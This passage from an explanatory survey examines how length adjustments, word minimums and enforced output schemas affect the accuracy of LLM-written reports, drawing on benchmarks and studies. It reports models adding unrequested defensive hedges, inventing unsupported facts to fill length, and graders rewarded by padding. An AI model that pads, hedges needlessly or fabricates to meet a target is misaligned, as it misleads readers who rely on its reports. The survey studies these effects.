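Dividing errors by length removes this penalty but rewards padding, because every error-free sentence lowers the error rate. *DEER*'s measure of factual accuracy has the same weakness, since it divides the number of supported claims by the number of claims checkable against sources. If 40 of a report's 60 checkable claims have support, the report scores 67%. Adding 40 easily sourced facts of no interest to the reader raises the score to 80% (80 of 100 claims), although the 20 unsupported claims remain.

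### Two ways to adjust for length

Researchers can also correct a grader's results afterwards. The best-known correction dates from 2024, when Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues introduced *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. In AlpacaEval, an automated grader compares a model's answers to a set of instructions with those of a baseline model, and the model's score is its win rate. The correction estimates how much of that win rate goes with length. Leaving out a term for the difficulty of each instruction, it models the chance that answer A beats answer B as

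P(A beats B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B + φ · tanh(d / s))

Here θ is the strength of each model, d is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of such differences, and φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict. The tanh function limits the influence of extreme differences, and σ converts the total into a probability. After fitting the equation, the researchers set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate.

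Suppose model A has a small advantage in strength, θ_A − θ_B = 0.2, and its answers are one standard deviation longer. With φ = 0.8, the length term is 0.8 × tanh(1) = 0.61, so the grader chooses A with probability σ(0.81), or 69%. Without the length term, A's win rate is σ(0.2), or 55%, so most of its lead over 50% was associated with length.

The other method measures how much information the extra text contains. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) summarises work by Hu and colleagues (2024), who split a win rate into desirability, which does not depend on length, and information mass, which does. They measure information mass with conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable a text is given the request, and argue that longer answers win more often mainly because they contain more information.

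A simplified version of the idea, with D for desirability and M for information mass in bits, is

P(A beats B) = σ(D_A − D_B + λ(M_A − M_B))

In the invented example below, someone adds 400 tokens to a report and a grader compares the longer version with the original. Desirability stays the same, and λ is 0.001 per bit.

| Added text | Bits per token | Added information mass | Chance that the longer version wins |
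|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier paragraphs, repeated | 0.1 | 40 bits | 51% |
| A new, relevant comparison | 2 | 800 bits | 69% |
| Text on an unrelated subject | 3 | 1,200 bits | 77% |

An adjustment based only on length would treat these three additions alike, because each adds 400 tokens. Information mass is lower for repetition than for new material, since a language model can easily predict a paragraph it has just read. But it does not distinguish useful material from useless, and the unrelated text has the highest information mass. A grader therefore has to recognise irrelevance and falsehood and account for them through desirability.

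### Whether adjustment removes credit for real content

Critics of these adjustments can reasonably object that thoroughness makes reports longer. If an agent reads more sources, finds an extra risk and spends 300 words on it, a length adjustment may remove some of the credit it earned.

*RubricAtlas* gives a hint of this. Under DeepSeek, agents that read more web pages wrote more complete reports, by about 1.2 points for each log unit of pages read. The figure fell to 1.0 when the researchers also controlled for length. The drop is well within the margin of error, but it is what one would expect if reading more pages raises scores partly by making reports longer.

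The method of adjusting for length can also affect which agent ranks first. Claude Opus 5.5, which wrote the longest reports on average, came first in *RubricAtlas* both before and after a regression adjustment. Wang and colleagues also compared only reports on the same task whose lengths were within 20% of each other. In these 1,607 pairs, GLM-5.3 won 60% of its comparisons and Claude won 52%, although the researchers consider the order unresolved. Matching by length excludes pairs in which one agent wrote much more, which may be where the extra length was most useful.

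There is also good evidence for adjusting scores for length. The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval agreed more closely than the original with human votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, with a rank correlation of 0.98 rather than 0.94. If the adjustment had mainly removed credit for useful content, agreement should have fallen, particularly since people often prefer longer answers.

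*One Bias After Another* also tested its reward models after cancelling the length signal inside them. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy at recognising verbose correct solutions rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, and its accuracy on concise ones hardly changed. DeBERTa's accuracy on verbose solutions fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, about what it would get by guessing. Its original high score had apparently come from choosing long answers rather than from recognising correct maths.

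Adjusting scores for length is easier to defend when comparing models than when judging a single report. A company choosing between two research agents may want to know which does better work at a given length. A client with one report wants to know whether it covers the risks, and has no reason to score it lower for taking 12 pages to do so.

For single reports, looking for redundancy directly makes more sense. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* describes ConCISE, a metric that produces compressed versions of an answer and uses an automated grader to check that they keep its meaning. If half the words can be cut without losing meaning, the answer was padded. This test would miss an irrelevant or invented paragraph, though, because removing it changes the meaning.

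## What a minimum word count makes a model write

Suppose a manager gives a model a 220-word project draft and asks for a formal report of at least 500 words. The draft contains everything the model knows about the project, about 20 claims. The report has to be at least 280 words longer than the draft, and to make up the difference the model can restate the claims, add general background, hedge the claims or make new ones.

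Chang (2026) ran a very similar test in *A Harness Reducing over-Defensive Writing in Agents by Isolating Objections*. He gave GPT-6.1 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, 25 drafts of about that size and asked it to expand each into a report for a supervisor. He asked for about 500 words rather than at least 500, but the model still had to more than double the text.

### Whether the model reaches the minimum

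A current model will usually reach a 500-word minimum. Chang's counts imply that the reports averaged about 505 words. It is less certain that a model will reach a much longer minimum, and most published measurements come from older models.

*LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models released by spring 2025 on 360 tasks at ten lengths from 16 to 8,192 words. It used each length as an exact target, a maximum and a minimum. On a scale where 100 means full compliance, six models averaged above 90 on minimums, while 19 did on maximums. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 97 on minimums, and GPT-4o scored 73. Exact targets were the hardest, and 23 of the 26 models scored below 60 on them.

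The scoring rule for exact targets is lenient towards long answers. If d is the deviation as a share of the target, then

score = 100e^(5d) if the text is too short (d < 0)  
score = 100e^(−2d) otherwise

A text that is 20% too short scores 37, and one that is 20% too long scores 67. Zhang and colleagues justify the difference by pointing out that users can delete surplus text, but users first have to work out which sentences are surplus.

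Most failures came at the longest lengths. When told to write 8,192 words, models stopped early, refused or otherwise avoided the task in more than 10% of cases on average. Even o3-mini, the best at following length instructions, often refused the longest requests.

Models are also poor at estimating how much they have written. When asked for their word counts, they tended to overestimate the length of long texts that had fallen short of the requested length. One small model, GLM-4-9B-Chat, reported whatever number the instruction had asked for. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) found that the estimates of three small open models got worse as the text grew.

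Larger models and models that reason before answering tend to be better at meeting a length target. *BeLLMan* (2025) tested models on summaries of 100 papers at lengths from 100 to 1,000 words, and larger models generally came closer to the target. Models that reason first can plan a word budget for each section. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this in LIFEBench when asked for an 8,192-word story, and it wrote 8,961 words. But the reasoning can be much longer than the answer. The same model wrote 5,910 words of reasoning for one answer of 1,088 words.

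Length may also be harder to control alongside other demands. *CCTU* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on tasks with an average of seven kinds of constraint, often including a length range. The models broke constraints in more than half of cases, but that figure covers every kind of constraint, not only length.

### What the extra text contains

Chang was mainly interested in defensive statements, which answer objections that nobody has raised. One draft set a target of cutting average processing time from 14 days to five by the end of December. The report correctly added that delivering the technology would not by itself show that the project had met its objectives, though nothing in the draft implied that it would.

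The 25 reports contained 59 added statements like this and kept only 409 of the 509 claims in the drafts. The typical report was more than twice as long as its draft but contained only 16 of the draft's 20 claims.

Defensive statements can't account for most of the added length. Each report had two or three, which even at 25 words each would fill only about 60 of the 280 extra words. The automated grader, a DeepSeek model, found just two unsupported facts across all 25 reports. Most of the other extra words were presumably explanation and restatement, although Chang did not classify them.

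He then tried to remove the defensive statements, with instructions that left the length target in place:

| Approach | Defensive statements added | Source claims kept | Unsupported facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 59 | 80% | 2 |
| "Avoid defensive writing" | 7 | 78% | 51 |
| Ignore doubts and claims that are not in the draft | 1 | 96% | no count given |
| Separate agents for reviewing, filtering and writing | 2 | 93% | 0 |

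Telling the model to avoid defensive writing left its reports at about 500 words but raised the number of unsupported facts from 2 to 51. The processing-time report suggests how this can happen. The new version stated that employee readiness was an essential part of the transition instead of raising a doubt about the technology, which turned a possible objection into a claim about the project. Chang used a single automated grader and no human annotators, so the exact counts deserve some caution, but the increase is large.

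The third instruction worked far better. The model still wrote about 500 words, so doubling the length of a draft does not force it to hedge or drop facts. Tripling or quadrupling it might, because there is only so much to explain about 20 claims.

Recent OpenAI models also hedge without being asked for a longer text. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 12 models rewrite paragraphs and compared the rewrites with the originals. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol added at least one ungrounded qualification to 40–60% of the paragraphs that analysed results, whereas versions from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 rarely did. A word minimum probably gives these models more room to hedge.

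New claims are most likely when the material doesn't cover the question. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) asked two small models three-part questions on subjects such as UK immigration, and gave them reference material that often covered only one or two parts. On the uncovered parts, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims 71% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 90%. After Mohammadi added one sentence telling the models to answer only from the material and to say when it did not cover something, the rates fell to 0% and 6%.

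His prompts had no minimum length, and a minimum could conflict with that sentence. When a model reports that it has no information on a third of the question, it has less to write about. If it still has to reach 600 words, it must repeat itself or go beyond the material.

Some report prompts explicitly allow the model to go beyond the retrieved documents. The prompt in *ReportLogic* (2026) requires at least 3,000 words of continuous prose, with at least four sentences in every paragraph and no lists or tables. It tells the model to write from its own expertise as well as the documents, and includes an "Expansion Policy" for when the retrieved evidence is insufficient. Much of what the model adds from its own knowledge may be correct, but readers can't confirm it from the documents.

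Restating material in a closing summary gives a model another chance to drop a qualifier such as "most" or "may". Even with the extra sentence, Mohammadi's models sometimes overstated the material, for example by turning "Most programmes require 6.5" into a statement that the required score was 6.5. The stronger of his two automated graders found unsupported additions like this in 17% to 19% of the covered parts.

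### Asking for the same text at five lengths

In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as a virus, changing only the requested length. An automated system split each answer into individual claims and checked them against Wikipedia, then checked any that Wikipedia did not support against Google results.

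In the biographies, the share of supported facts fell from 94.5% at about 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. In the descriptions, it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

These are averages over the whole text, so they understate the drop in the added part. Suppose the number of facts grows in proportion to the number of words, and the first 100 words of a long biography are as accurate as a short one. Then the accuracy of the other 400 words, a, satisfies

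0.2 × 94.5 + 0.8a = 90.5

which gives a = 89.5%. About 10.5% of the added facts would be unsupported, compared with 5.5% in the short version. The same calculation for the descriptions gives 3.4% and 1.9%. In both cases, the extra text is nearly twice as error-prone as the original.

Zhao and colleagues considered three explanations. The first was that early errors lead to later ones, but when they made the first sentence of each biography false, the sentences that followed were about as accurate as before. The second was that a long preceding text makes the model less accurate, but when they varied the length of an opening section, the accuracy of a fixed 200-word section on the person's career barely changed.

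The remaining explanation was that the model runs out of facts it knows well and starts guessing. An experiment tested this by comparing 400 words on one part of a person's life with 200 words on each of two parts. Splitting the same total length between two topics raised accuracy by 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points, which best fits this explanation.

Some of the decline could come from how the facts were checked. Later facts are likely to be more obscure, so a true one may be harder to confirm in Wikipedia or a page of search results. The model, GPT-4o, is also old now and wrote from memory. An agent that can search will run out of material more slowly. Because the researchers chose the lengths, their results don't show whether unprompted rambling is a sign of uncertainty about the facts.

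Broader quality scores do not show the same steady decline. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o grade answers to 200 of the LIFEBench tasks for relevance, accuracy, coherence, clarity, and breadth and depth. For most models the score peaked at a requested length of 512 or 1,024 words. Beyond that it commonly fell by less than one point out of ten, and several of the stronger models returned to their peak score at 8,192 words. The researchers concluded that models do not generally repeat themselves to meet a length requirement, though they found meaningless repetition in many outputs longer than 8,192 words, all from open models.

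For half of the 20 models graded, the correlation between actual length and quality was above 0.6. But the requested lengths started at 16 words, and a 16-word answer can hardly score well on breadth and depth. The correlation is therefore weak evidence about whether a 1,000-word report would improve at 1,500 words.

Extra space can improve a report when a model has more relevant material to include. In *MA-Bench* (2026), models write operational planning briefs of up to 3,000 words, and an automated grader scores them against a rubric. Without the cap, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 0.485 to 0.562 and GPT-5.4's from 0.370 to 0.493. Astra wrote three times as much and scored 16% higher, so the added text raised the score much less per word than the original text did, but it did contain relevant material. Removing the cap was enough to get that material without setting a minimum.

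### How added claims add up

Even if new claims are as reliable as the old ones, adding them makes an error somewhere in the report more likely. If each of n claims is independently wrong with probability p, the chance that the report contains no errors is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, a report with 20 claims has a 67% chance of containing no errors, and one with 60 claims has a 30% chance.

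Repeating old claims doesn't have this effect, provided the wording keeps the meaning. If a report states the same 20 claims three times each, it has 60 statements but only 20 chances to be wrong, because a restatement is wrong exactly when the original is. What matters is the number of distinct claims:

| Report | Distinct claims | Expected number of false claims | Chance of no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
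| Original | 20 | 0.4 | 67% |
| Original, with every claim stated three times | 20 | 0.4 | 67% |
| Original plus 40 equally reliable claims | 60 | 1.2 | 30% |
| Original plus 40 claims that are wrong 4% of the time | 60 | 2.0 | 13% |

The last row assumes that added claims are twice as likely to be wrong, roughly as in the calculation from Zhao and colleagues' results. In practice, errors are not perfectly independent. In Zhao and colleagues' biographies, an unsupported fact made the next one slightly more likely to be unsupported (a correlation of about 0.1), but the effect almost disappeared two facts later. This clustering makes an error-free report a little more likely than the formula suggests.

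A longer report can also contain more useful claims. The 60-claim report in the third row has about 59 true claims, compared with just under 20 in the original, and a reader who needs broad coverage may gladly accept one error in exchange. The trade is bad when the extra claims are there only to reach a word count, and worse in documents where a single false statement does serious damage, such as a court filing.

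### Where to set the limit

Minimum lengths exist because models sometimes submit almost nothing. GitHub dealt with such a case in its agentic workflows, where AI agents do jobs such as filing issues (entries in a project's list of bugs and tasks). Under GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), the agent can't write to the project directly. It submits the issue it wants to create, a gateway checks the submission against a schema, and a separate job with write permission creates the issue.

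Placeholder text was still getting through, so in June 2026 the project merged GitHub's *Enforce minimum create_issue body length in safe outputs schema and validator* (2026), which requires issue bodies to have at least 20 characters. The limit catches "TBD" and "TODO: write summary" (19 characters), but "To be completed later" (21) still passes. It gives an agent almost no reason to pad, because any real description of a bug is longer than 20 characters.

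A minimum close to the typical length of a good report rejects many good reports. Suppose the lengths of good incident reports are normally distributed, with a mean of 800 words and a standard deviation of 200. A minimum of 200 words would reject about one good report in 740, while a minimum of 600 would reject 16%. A minimum of 800 would reject half, and those reports would need an average of 160 more words to pass. Most of the placeholders and truncated files would already have failed at 200, so raising the minimum mainly affects good reports.

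A length range can discourage padding as well as omission. *MIRA* (2026), a research agent that writes illustrated reports, has a concise mode that requires 300 to 2,000 characters. It counts only visible prose, excluding spaces and web addresses, and rejects repetitive padding. A report on a thin subject can therefore be a sixth as long as one on a rich subject.

The range can also vary with the task. *ACE-RL* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used a large model to estimate a suitable word count for each of 32,000 writing instructions. In training, an answer gets the full length reward if it is within 20% of the estimate, so 1,600 to 2,400 words for an estimate of 2,000. Outside that range the reward declines gradually, and an answer of 1,000 words still gets 86% of the full reward.

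If the manager's request used an estimate of 300 words, a report of 240 to 360 words would be accepted, and the model would have no reason to stretch it to 500. But an estimate of 700 would require at least 560 words, which is worse than the manager's original minimum. The right length is especially hard to estimate for research agents because it depends on what the agent finds. If a search for security flaws turns up only one, a target chosen before the search may be far too long.

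## What an enforced schema guarantees and what it does to the content

Unlike a requested word count, an enforced schema is guaranteed to be met, but the guarantee covers only the report's form. Several research teams have found that enforcement makes field values wrong more often, while others have found small improvements. The added errors seem to come mainly from prompts and schemas that leave a model no room to reason before it answers. Blocking invalid tokens probably does little harm by itself.

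### How constrained decoding works

A language model writes one token at a time. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and software then picks one, either at random according to those probabilities or by taking the likeliest. Constrained decoding narrows the choice. The software converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for what can come next at each point in the output, and then repeats these steps:

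1. Find the tokens that the grammar allows after the text written so far.
2. Set the probability of every other token to zero, which engineers call masking.
3. Divide the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Pick a token and add it to the output.

If the model gives token v the probability p(v), and Z is the combined probability of all allowed tokens, the new probability is

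p′(v) = p(v) / Z if v is allowed  
p′(v) = 0 otherwise

Suppose a model reports on a security flaw that exposed customer records for 12 days. The schema requires `severity` to be "low", "medium" or "high" and `days_open` to be an integer. The correct values are "high" and 12. The schema fixes the brackets, quotation marks and field names, and some software inserts them without running the model. The model chooses only the two values. In the invented figures below, each value is a single token.

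| Field | Value | Model's probability | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `severity` | "critical" | 50% | 0% |
| | "high" | 30% | 60% |
| | "medium" | 15% | 30% |
| | "low" | 5% | 10% |
| `days_open` | 12 | 80% | 84% |
| | 15 | 15% | 16% |
| | "twelve" | 5% | 0% |

Six combinations remain after masking. All six are valid, and five are wrong.

Without masking, the model would produce a valid output 47.5% of the time (0.50 × 0.95) and a correct one 24% of the time (0.30 × 0.80). With masking, every output is valid and 50.5% are correct. But the share of valid but wrong outputs also rises, from 23.5% to 49.5%, because masking redistributes the probability of invalid outputs to both right and wrong valid ones. A valid report is correct 50.5% of the time in both cases.

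Masking can also lead a model to write a wrong value. Geng and colleagues describe a hypothetical model about to write "89,000" in a field that allows only digits. The software blocks the comma, and the model, now in an unfamiliar position, may add too many zeros and write 890000.

Even the guarantee of validity depends on the software. Geng and colleagues tested six constrained decoding systems on schemas from a collection of nearly 10,000 in real use. Among schemas with 100 to 500 fields, OpenAI's system accepted only 9%, but its output complied with every schema it accepted. Guidance, an open-source system, accepted 60% and produced compliant output for 41%. XGrammar, another open-source system, allowed some invalid output in 38 of the 45 feature categories in JSON Schema's official test suite. These results date from early 2025, and support has probably improved since.

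### Valid outputs with wrong values

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) measures how often valid output contains the right values. The researchers gave 21 models a source text, a question and a schema, and compared each value in the output with a reference answer. The sources were 5,000 sets of encyclopedia passages, 209 scanned documents and 115 recorded meetings. Every model received the documents and meetings as text, so the scores don't measure how well it processes images or audio.

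| Source | Most accurate model | Correct values | Outputs that fit the schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | GLM-4.7 | 83.0% | 97.2% |
| Scanned documents | Gemma 4 31B | 67.2% | 99.5% |
| Meetings | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.7% | 86.0% |

In one meeting, the participants discussed a product for people aged 15 to 35. A model filled in the target age as "25 to 35", which is a plausible value of the right type, so no schema check would detect the error.

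The strict scoring gives a model no credit for "United States" if the reference answer is "American", or for a correct list in a different order. A softer measure that gives partial credit for shared words raises the best score for meetings to 46.4%. The researchers work for the company behind one of the tested models, Interfaze-Beta, though the model did not come first on any of the three sources.

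Pass rate was a poor basis for choosing a model for the meetings. Qwen3-30B and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B both produced valid output 99.1% of the time, but only 19.7% and 15.2% of their values were correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed the schema far more often but got more values right.

In these tests, the schema appeared only in the prompt. Singh and colleagues also enforced it for three models on the meetings. An output that fails the schema scores zero, so dividing the share of correct values by the pass rate roughly estimates the accuracy of the outputs that passed.

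| Model | Schema | Pass rate | Correct values | Correct values in passing outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Shown | 86.0% | 23.7% | 27.6% |
| | Enforced | 95.6% | 27.0% | 28.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Shown | 77.3% | 19.0% | 24.6% |
| | Enforced | 86.9% | 21.2% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | Shown | 86.9% | 18.0% | 20.7% |
| | Enforced | 80.8% | 17.3% | 21.4% |

Enforcement affected how many outputs passed, but the accuracy of the passing outputs changed by less than a point, much as in the two-field example. GPT-5.4's pass rate fell, which shows that enforcement through a provider's service can fail in practice. Some outputs may have hit the 2,048-token limit before they were complete.

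### Where validity does track quality

Schema validity looks much more useful in *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested GPT-4o mini, a small and now rather old model, on five business tasks using six software setups. They ran each of 300 task instances three times in each setup, and 68.4% of the 5,400 outputs were valid.

Three of the setups produced valid output at least 99.8% of the time and had average quality scores between 0.91 and 0.94 out of 1. The other three produced valid output only 33% to 39% of the time and averaged between 0.31 and 0.37. If invalid outputs scored zero, as the results suggest, the valid outputs from every setup averaged between 0.91 and 0.95. The schema check therefore accounted for nearly all of the difference in quality scores between the setups.

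The cause of the invalid outputs is less clear. The setup that used only OpenAI's own library produced valid output 38.8% of the time in the main experiment, but 100% of the time in a follow-up with 25 instances. On three of the five tasks, exactly a third of its outputs were valid. Each instance ran three times, so a technical fault in two of the three runs would produce this pattern, and a schema check is very good at catching that sort of failure.

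It is less good at catching errors in an output that otherwise works. Shapiro and colleagues flagged any output that scored below 0.99:

| Task | Valid outputs | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about policies | 609 | 370 | 61% |
| Extracting data from invoices and complaints | 1,194 | 642 | 54% |
| Routing support requests | 551 | 175 | 32% |
| Writing database queries | 600 | 94 | 16% |
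| Summarising reports | 737 | 9 | 1% |

One wrong field can be enough to flag an output, and no human reviewer has confirmed that the flagged outputs contain errors. The low figure for summaries may also mean that the automated scoring was easier to pass. Still, an accounts department that posts every schema-valid invoice record without checking it would probably post many with at least one mistake.

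Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested tool calls, which are a model's structured requests for a program to run a function. Without schema enforcement, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B produced valid calls every time, and 55.5% and 54.5% of those calls, respectively, were correct. Enforcing the schema changed neither percentage.

For Qwen3-8B, enforcing the schema raised validity from 84.5% to 100% and accuracy from 52.0% to 57.5%. If the calls that were already valid did not change, about a third of the newly valid calls were correct. Before enforcement, some correct calls had probably failed only because of their format.

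### The dispute over whether enforcement makes answers worse

Tam, Wu and colleagues reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) that models reasoned worse when they had to answer in a structured format. They tested five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, on school maths, tracking swapped objects and joining the last letters of words. The models usually did best in free text, worse when the prompt asked for a format such as JSON, and generally worst in JSON mode, which enforces well-formed JSON.

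The order of the fields explains at least one of the large drops. On the last-letter task, every JSON-mode response from GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reasoning. A model generates text in order, so the reasoning came too late to affect the answer.

Some of the losses appeared without enforcement. GPT-3.5 Turbo got 74.7% of the maths problems right when the prompt only asked for JSON, but 49.3% when the prompt also specified the fields. Parsing errors were close to zero for this model, so they can't explain the drop.

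The results also varied by task and by the type of enforcement. On classification tasks, where a model picks from a fixed set of labels, JSON mode often matched or beat free text. When Tam and colleagues tried OpenAI's newer schema enforcement with GPT-4o mini, most of the losses shrank. The model's maths accuracy was 94.6% in free text, 87.0% in JSON mode and 91.7% with an enforced schema. On the last-letter task, it scored higher with the enforced schema than in free text, 86.1% to 83.1%.

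Geng and colleagues ran the same three reasoning tasks on Llama 3.1 8B, with a schema that had a reasoning field followed by an answer field. They compared the model's output with and without constrained decoding, and no constrained system did worse than the unconstrained model:

| Task | Unconstrained | Four constrained systems |
|---|---|---|
| School maths | 80.1% | 81.6% to 83.8% |
| Last letters | 50.7% | 51.2% to 54.0% |
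| Swapped objects | 52.6% | 52.6% to 55.9% |

These gains are small and come from a single model. They also don't show how the model would have done in free text, because the unconstrained version had to write JSON too.

*The Format Tax* (2026) measures the effect of asking for a format separately from the effect of enforcing it. Models averaged 61.5% accuracy in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format and 55.7% when software also enforced it. Asking for the format accounts for 4.2 points of the 5.8-point loss. Enforcement raised compliance with the format from 55.7% to 92.2% and had little further effect on accuracy.

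Verma ran a similar comparison on 200 maths problems and reached the opposite conclusion:

| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

Requesting JSON helped two of the three models, but enforcing it lowered accuracy for all three. Llama 3.1 8B dropped 25 points, whereas Geng and colleagues found a small gain for the same model on the same kind of maths problem. A weakness in the model can't explain both results, so the difference must come from the prompt, the grammar or the software.

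A mistake in the first version of this experiment shows how easily a test can produce a false format effect. Qwen3-8B scored only 27.2% in free text, although it normally gets about 92% of these problems right. Verma had left the model's reasoning mode on, and the model was hitting the token limit before it reached an answer.

### A proof that masking cannot hurt, and its conditions

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, offer the strongest defence of enforcement. They prove that masking can't lower the chance of a correct answer if the prompt, any earlier reasoning and the expected format stay the same. Suppose the correct answer has T tokens and the model would write it with probability P. Masking divides the probability of each token by Z, the combined probability of the tokens allowed at that position, so the new probability is

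P / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

Each Z is at most 1, so the result is at least P. In the two-field example, the probability of the correct report rises from 24% to 24% / (0.50 × 0.95), or 50.5%.

The proof has several conditions:

- The schema must allow the correct answer. If the flaw's true severity is missing from the list of permitted values, enforcement makes a correct report impossible.
- An answer in the wrong format must count as wrong. If a tolerant grader would have accepted "89,000", blocking the comma can lower the score.
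- The software must pick tokens at random according to the rescaled probabilities. If it always takes the likeliest token, masking can still lead it to a wrong answer.

Every valid output gains probability or keeps what it had, but a wrong one may gain more than the right one, so the proof also doesn't show that valid outputs become more reliable.

Nguyen and colleagues then tested eleven open models with up to 32 billion parameters, the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour. With the same prompt and expected format, enforcing the schema consistently maintained or improved accuracy. The gains were more reliable, and reached 17.4%, when the schema also contained information about the answer, such as that it must have exactly four letters. Enforcing only the format made less difference, especially for models that already followed it well.

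This helps explain the classification results from 2024. When a task has a short list of possible answers, the list is useful information, and the schema restricts the model to it. A severity rating in a security review could benefit in the same way, but a paragraph of analysis probably couldn't, because a schema can specify very little about what a good one contains.

### The Constraint Tax

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) reports the largest losses. Its main experiment used three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal device. Each model attempted 1,000 computer-generated problems in each of five output modes, for a total of 15,000 outputs. The key comparison is between prompting for JSON and enforcing a schema that has room only for the answer.

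Enforcing the schema raised validity from 61.5% to 100%, but answer accuracy fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. The share of outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. A team that monitored only validity would have seen a large improvement and missed the drop in accuracy.

The loss is much smaller if only usable answers count. Without enforcement, many correct answers were inside malformed JSON, where a program couldn't read them. Counting only those in a usable form, accuracy fell from 12.0% to 11.0%. The results differ a great deal by task:

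| Task | Valid, requested | Correct in any form, requested | Correct and usable, requested | Correct and usable, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step arithmetic | 33.0% | 32.2% | 3.3% | 5.3% |
| Tracking swapped objects | 98.7% | 29.0% | 29.0% | 16.5% |
| True-or-false logic | 33.3% | 36.8% | 27.2% | 33.3% |

The models scored close to zero on the other two tasks in both modes. Enforcement produced more usable correct answers in arithmetic and logic, although without it the models wrote far more correct arithmetic answers in a form that no program could read. Enforcement clearly reduced the number of usable answers only in object tracking.

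In the calendar experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B turned 200 requests into calendar entries with a date, start time, duration, attendee and topic. The model got 91.5% of the entries right when the prompt asked for JSON, and 48.0% when software enforced the schema. Every output was valid in both conditions, so malformed output does not explain the gap. In one case, a request for a 30-minute meeting became a valid entry for 180 minutes, which a calendar program would accept.

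Of the 104 wrong entries under enforcement, 102 had only the duration field wrong. Without such errors, the enforced version would have been right 99% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the prompt alone. A general decline in the model's abilities would probably have affected the other fields too.

Masking is also an unlikely cause. Every entry was valid without enforcement, so a mask that blocks only invalid tokens would have had almost nothing to block. By the proof from Nguyen and colleagues, accuracy should then have stayed at about 91.5% or higher. Software that always picks the most likely token should have produced the same entries as before. The prompts may have differed between the two versions, or the software may have had a fault or been stricter than the schema, for example about spacing or field order. Ray found that one model's accuracy changed between two serving systems,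 and had to patch one of them to get it working.

The result still matters, because a company that turns on enforcement also gets any faults in the software, and its validity rate would not reveal the wrong durations. But the calendar figures are weak evidence that constrained decoding lowers accuracy in general, especially as Verma found no change for two models whose tool calls were already valid.

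Nor did enforcement hurt every model. SmolLM2-1.7B became more accurate in the main experiment because it was so poor at producing JSON without help. Ray defines the "constraint tax" as

tax = max(0, accuracy when requested − accuracy when enforced)

so an improvement appears as a tax of zero, and averaging the taxes of several models would overstate the cost.

Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy fell from 39.0% to 23.7% on the same kinds of problems as validity rose from 82.6% to 98.9%. The study tested no larger models, and all of its problems were synthetic and had one short correct answer, so its results are weak evidence of how a large current model would write a report.

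### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

A model can avoid much of the loss by working out its answer in free text before it fills in the schema. Developers can do this with two calls. In the first, the model answers without a required format. In the second, the same model or another one copies the answer into the required fields, and software enforces the schema only then.

Ray compared several versions of this idea on four small models, with 20 examples of each task:

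| Method | Valid | Correct and usable |
|---|---|---|
| JSON requested in the prompt | 70.0% | 24.5% |
| Enforced schema, answer only | 99.0% | 26.8% |
| Enforced schema with a field for reasoning | 97.8% | 36.5% |
| Free reasoning, then an enforced schema | 100.0% | 40.7% |

Moving from the answer-only schema to free reasoning raised accuracy by 13.9 points. Adding a reasoning field to the schema accounted for 9.7 of those points, so most of the gain came from letting the model reason at all. Postponing the format added the other 4.2 points, a small difference for an experiment of this size.

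The calendar experiment also had a delayed version, which scored 91.5%. Ray produced it by taking the entries from the prompt-only version and rewriting them in the same format, so it is not independent evidence for the method.

On the last-letter task, Nguyen and colleagues found a larger effect from postponing the format. In both columns of the table below, the model reasoned before answering, and software enforced the schema for the answer.

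| Model | Reasoning inside JSON | Free reasoning, then JSON |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 45.4% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 41.9% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.4% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 69.1% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 71.6% | 88.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 77.0% | 91.6% |

Five of the six models did better with free reasoning, and the average gain was 12 points. Some of that gain may come from the second step, in which a larger model, Qwen3-32B, converted the reasoning into JSON and could have corrected mistakes. For the two largest Qwen3.5 models, accuracy inside JSON also varied widely with the wording of the prompt, with standard deviations of 27 and 28 points.

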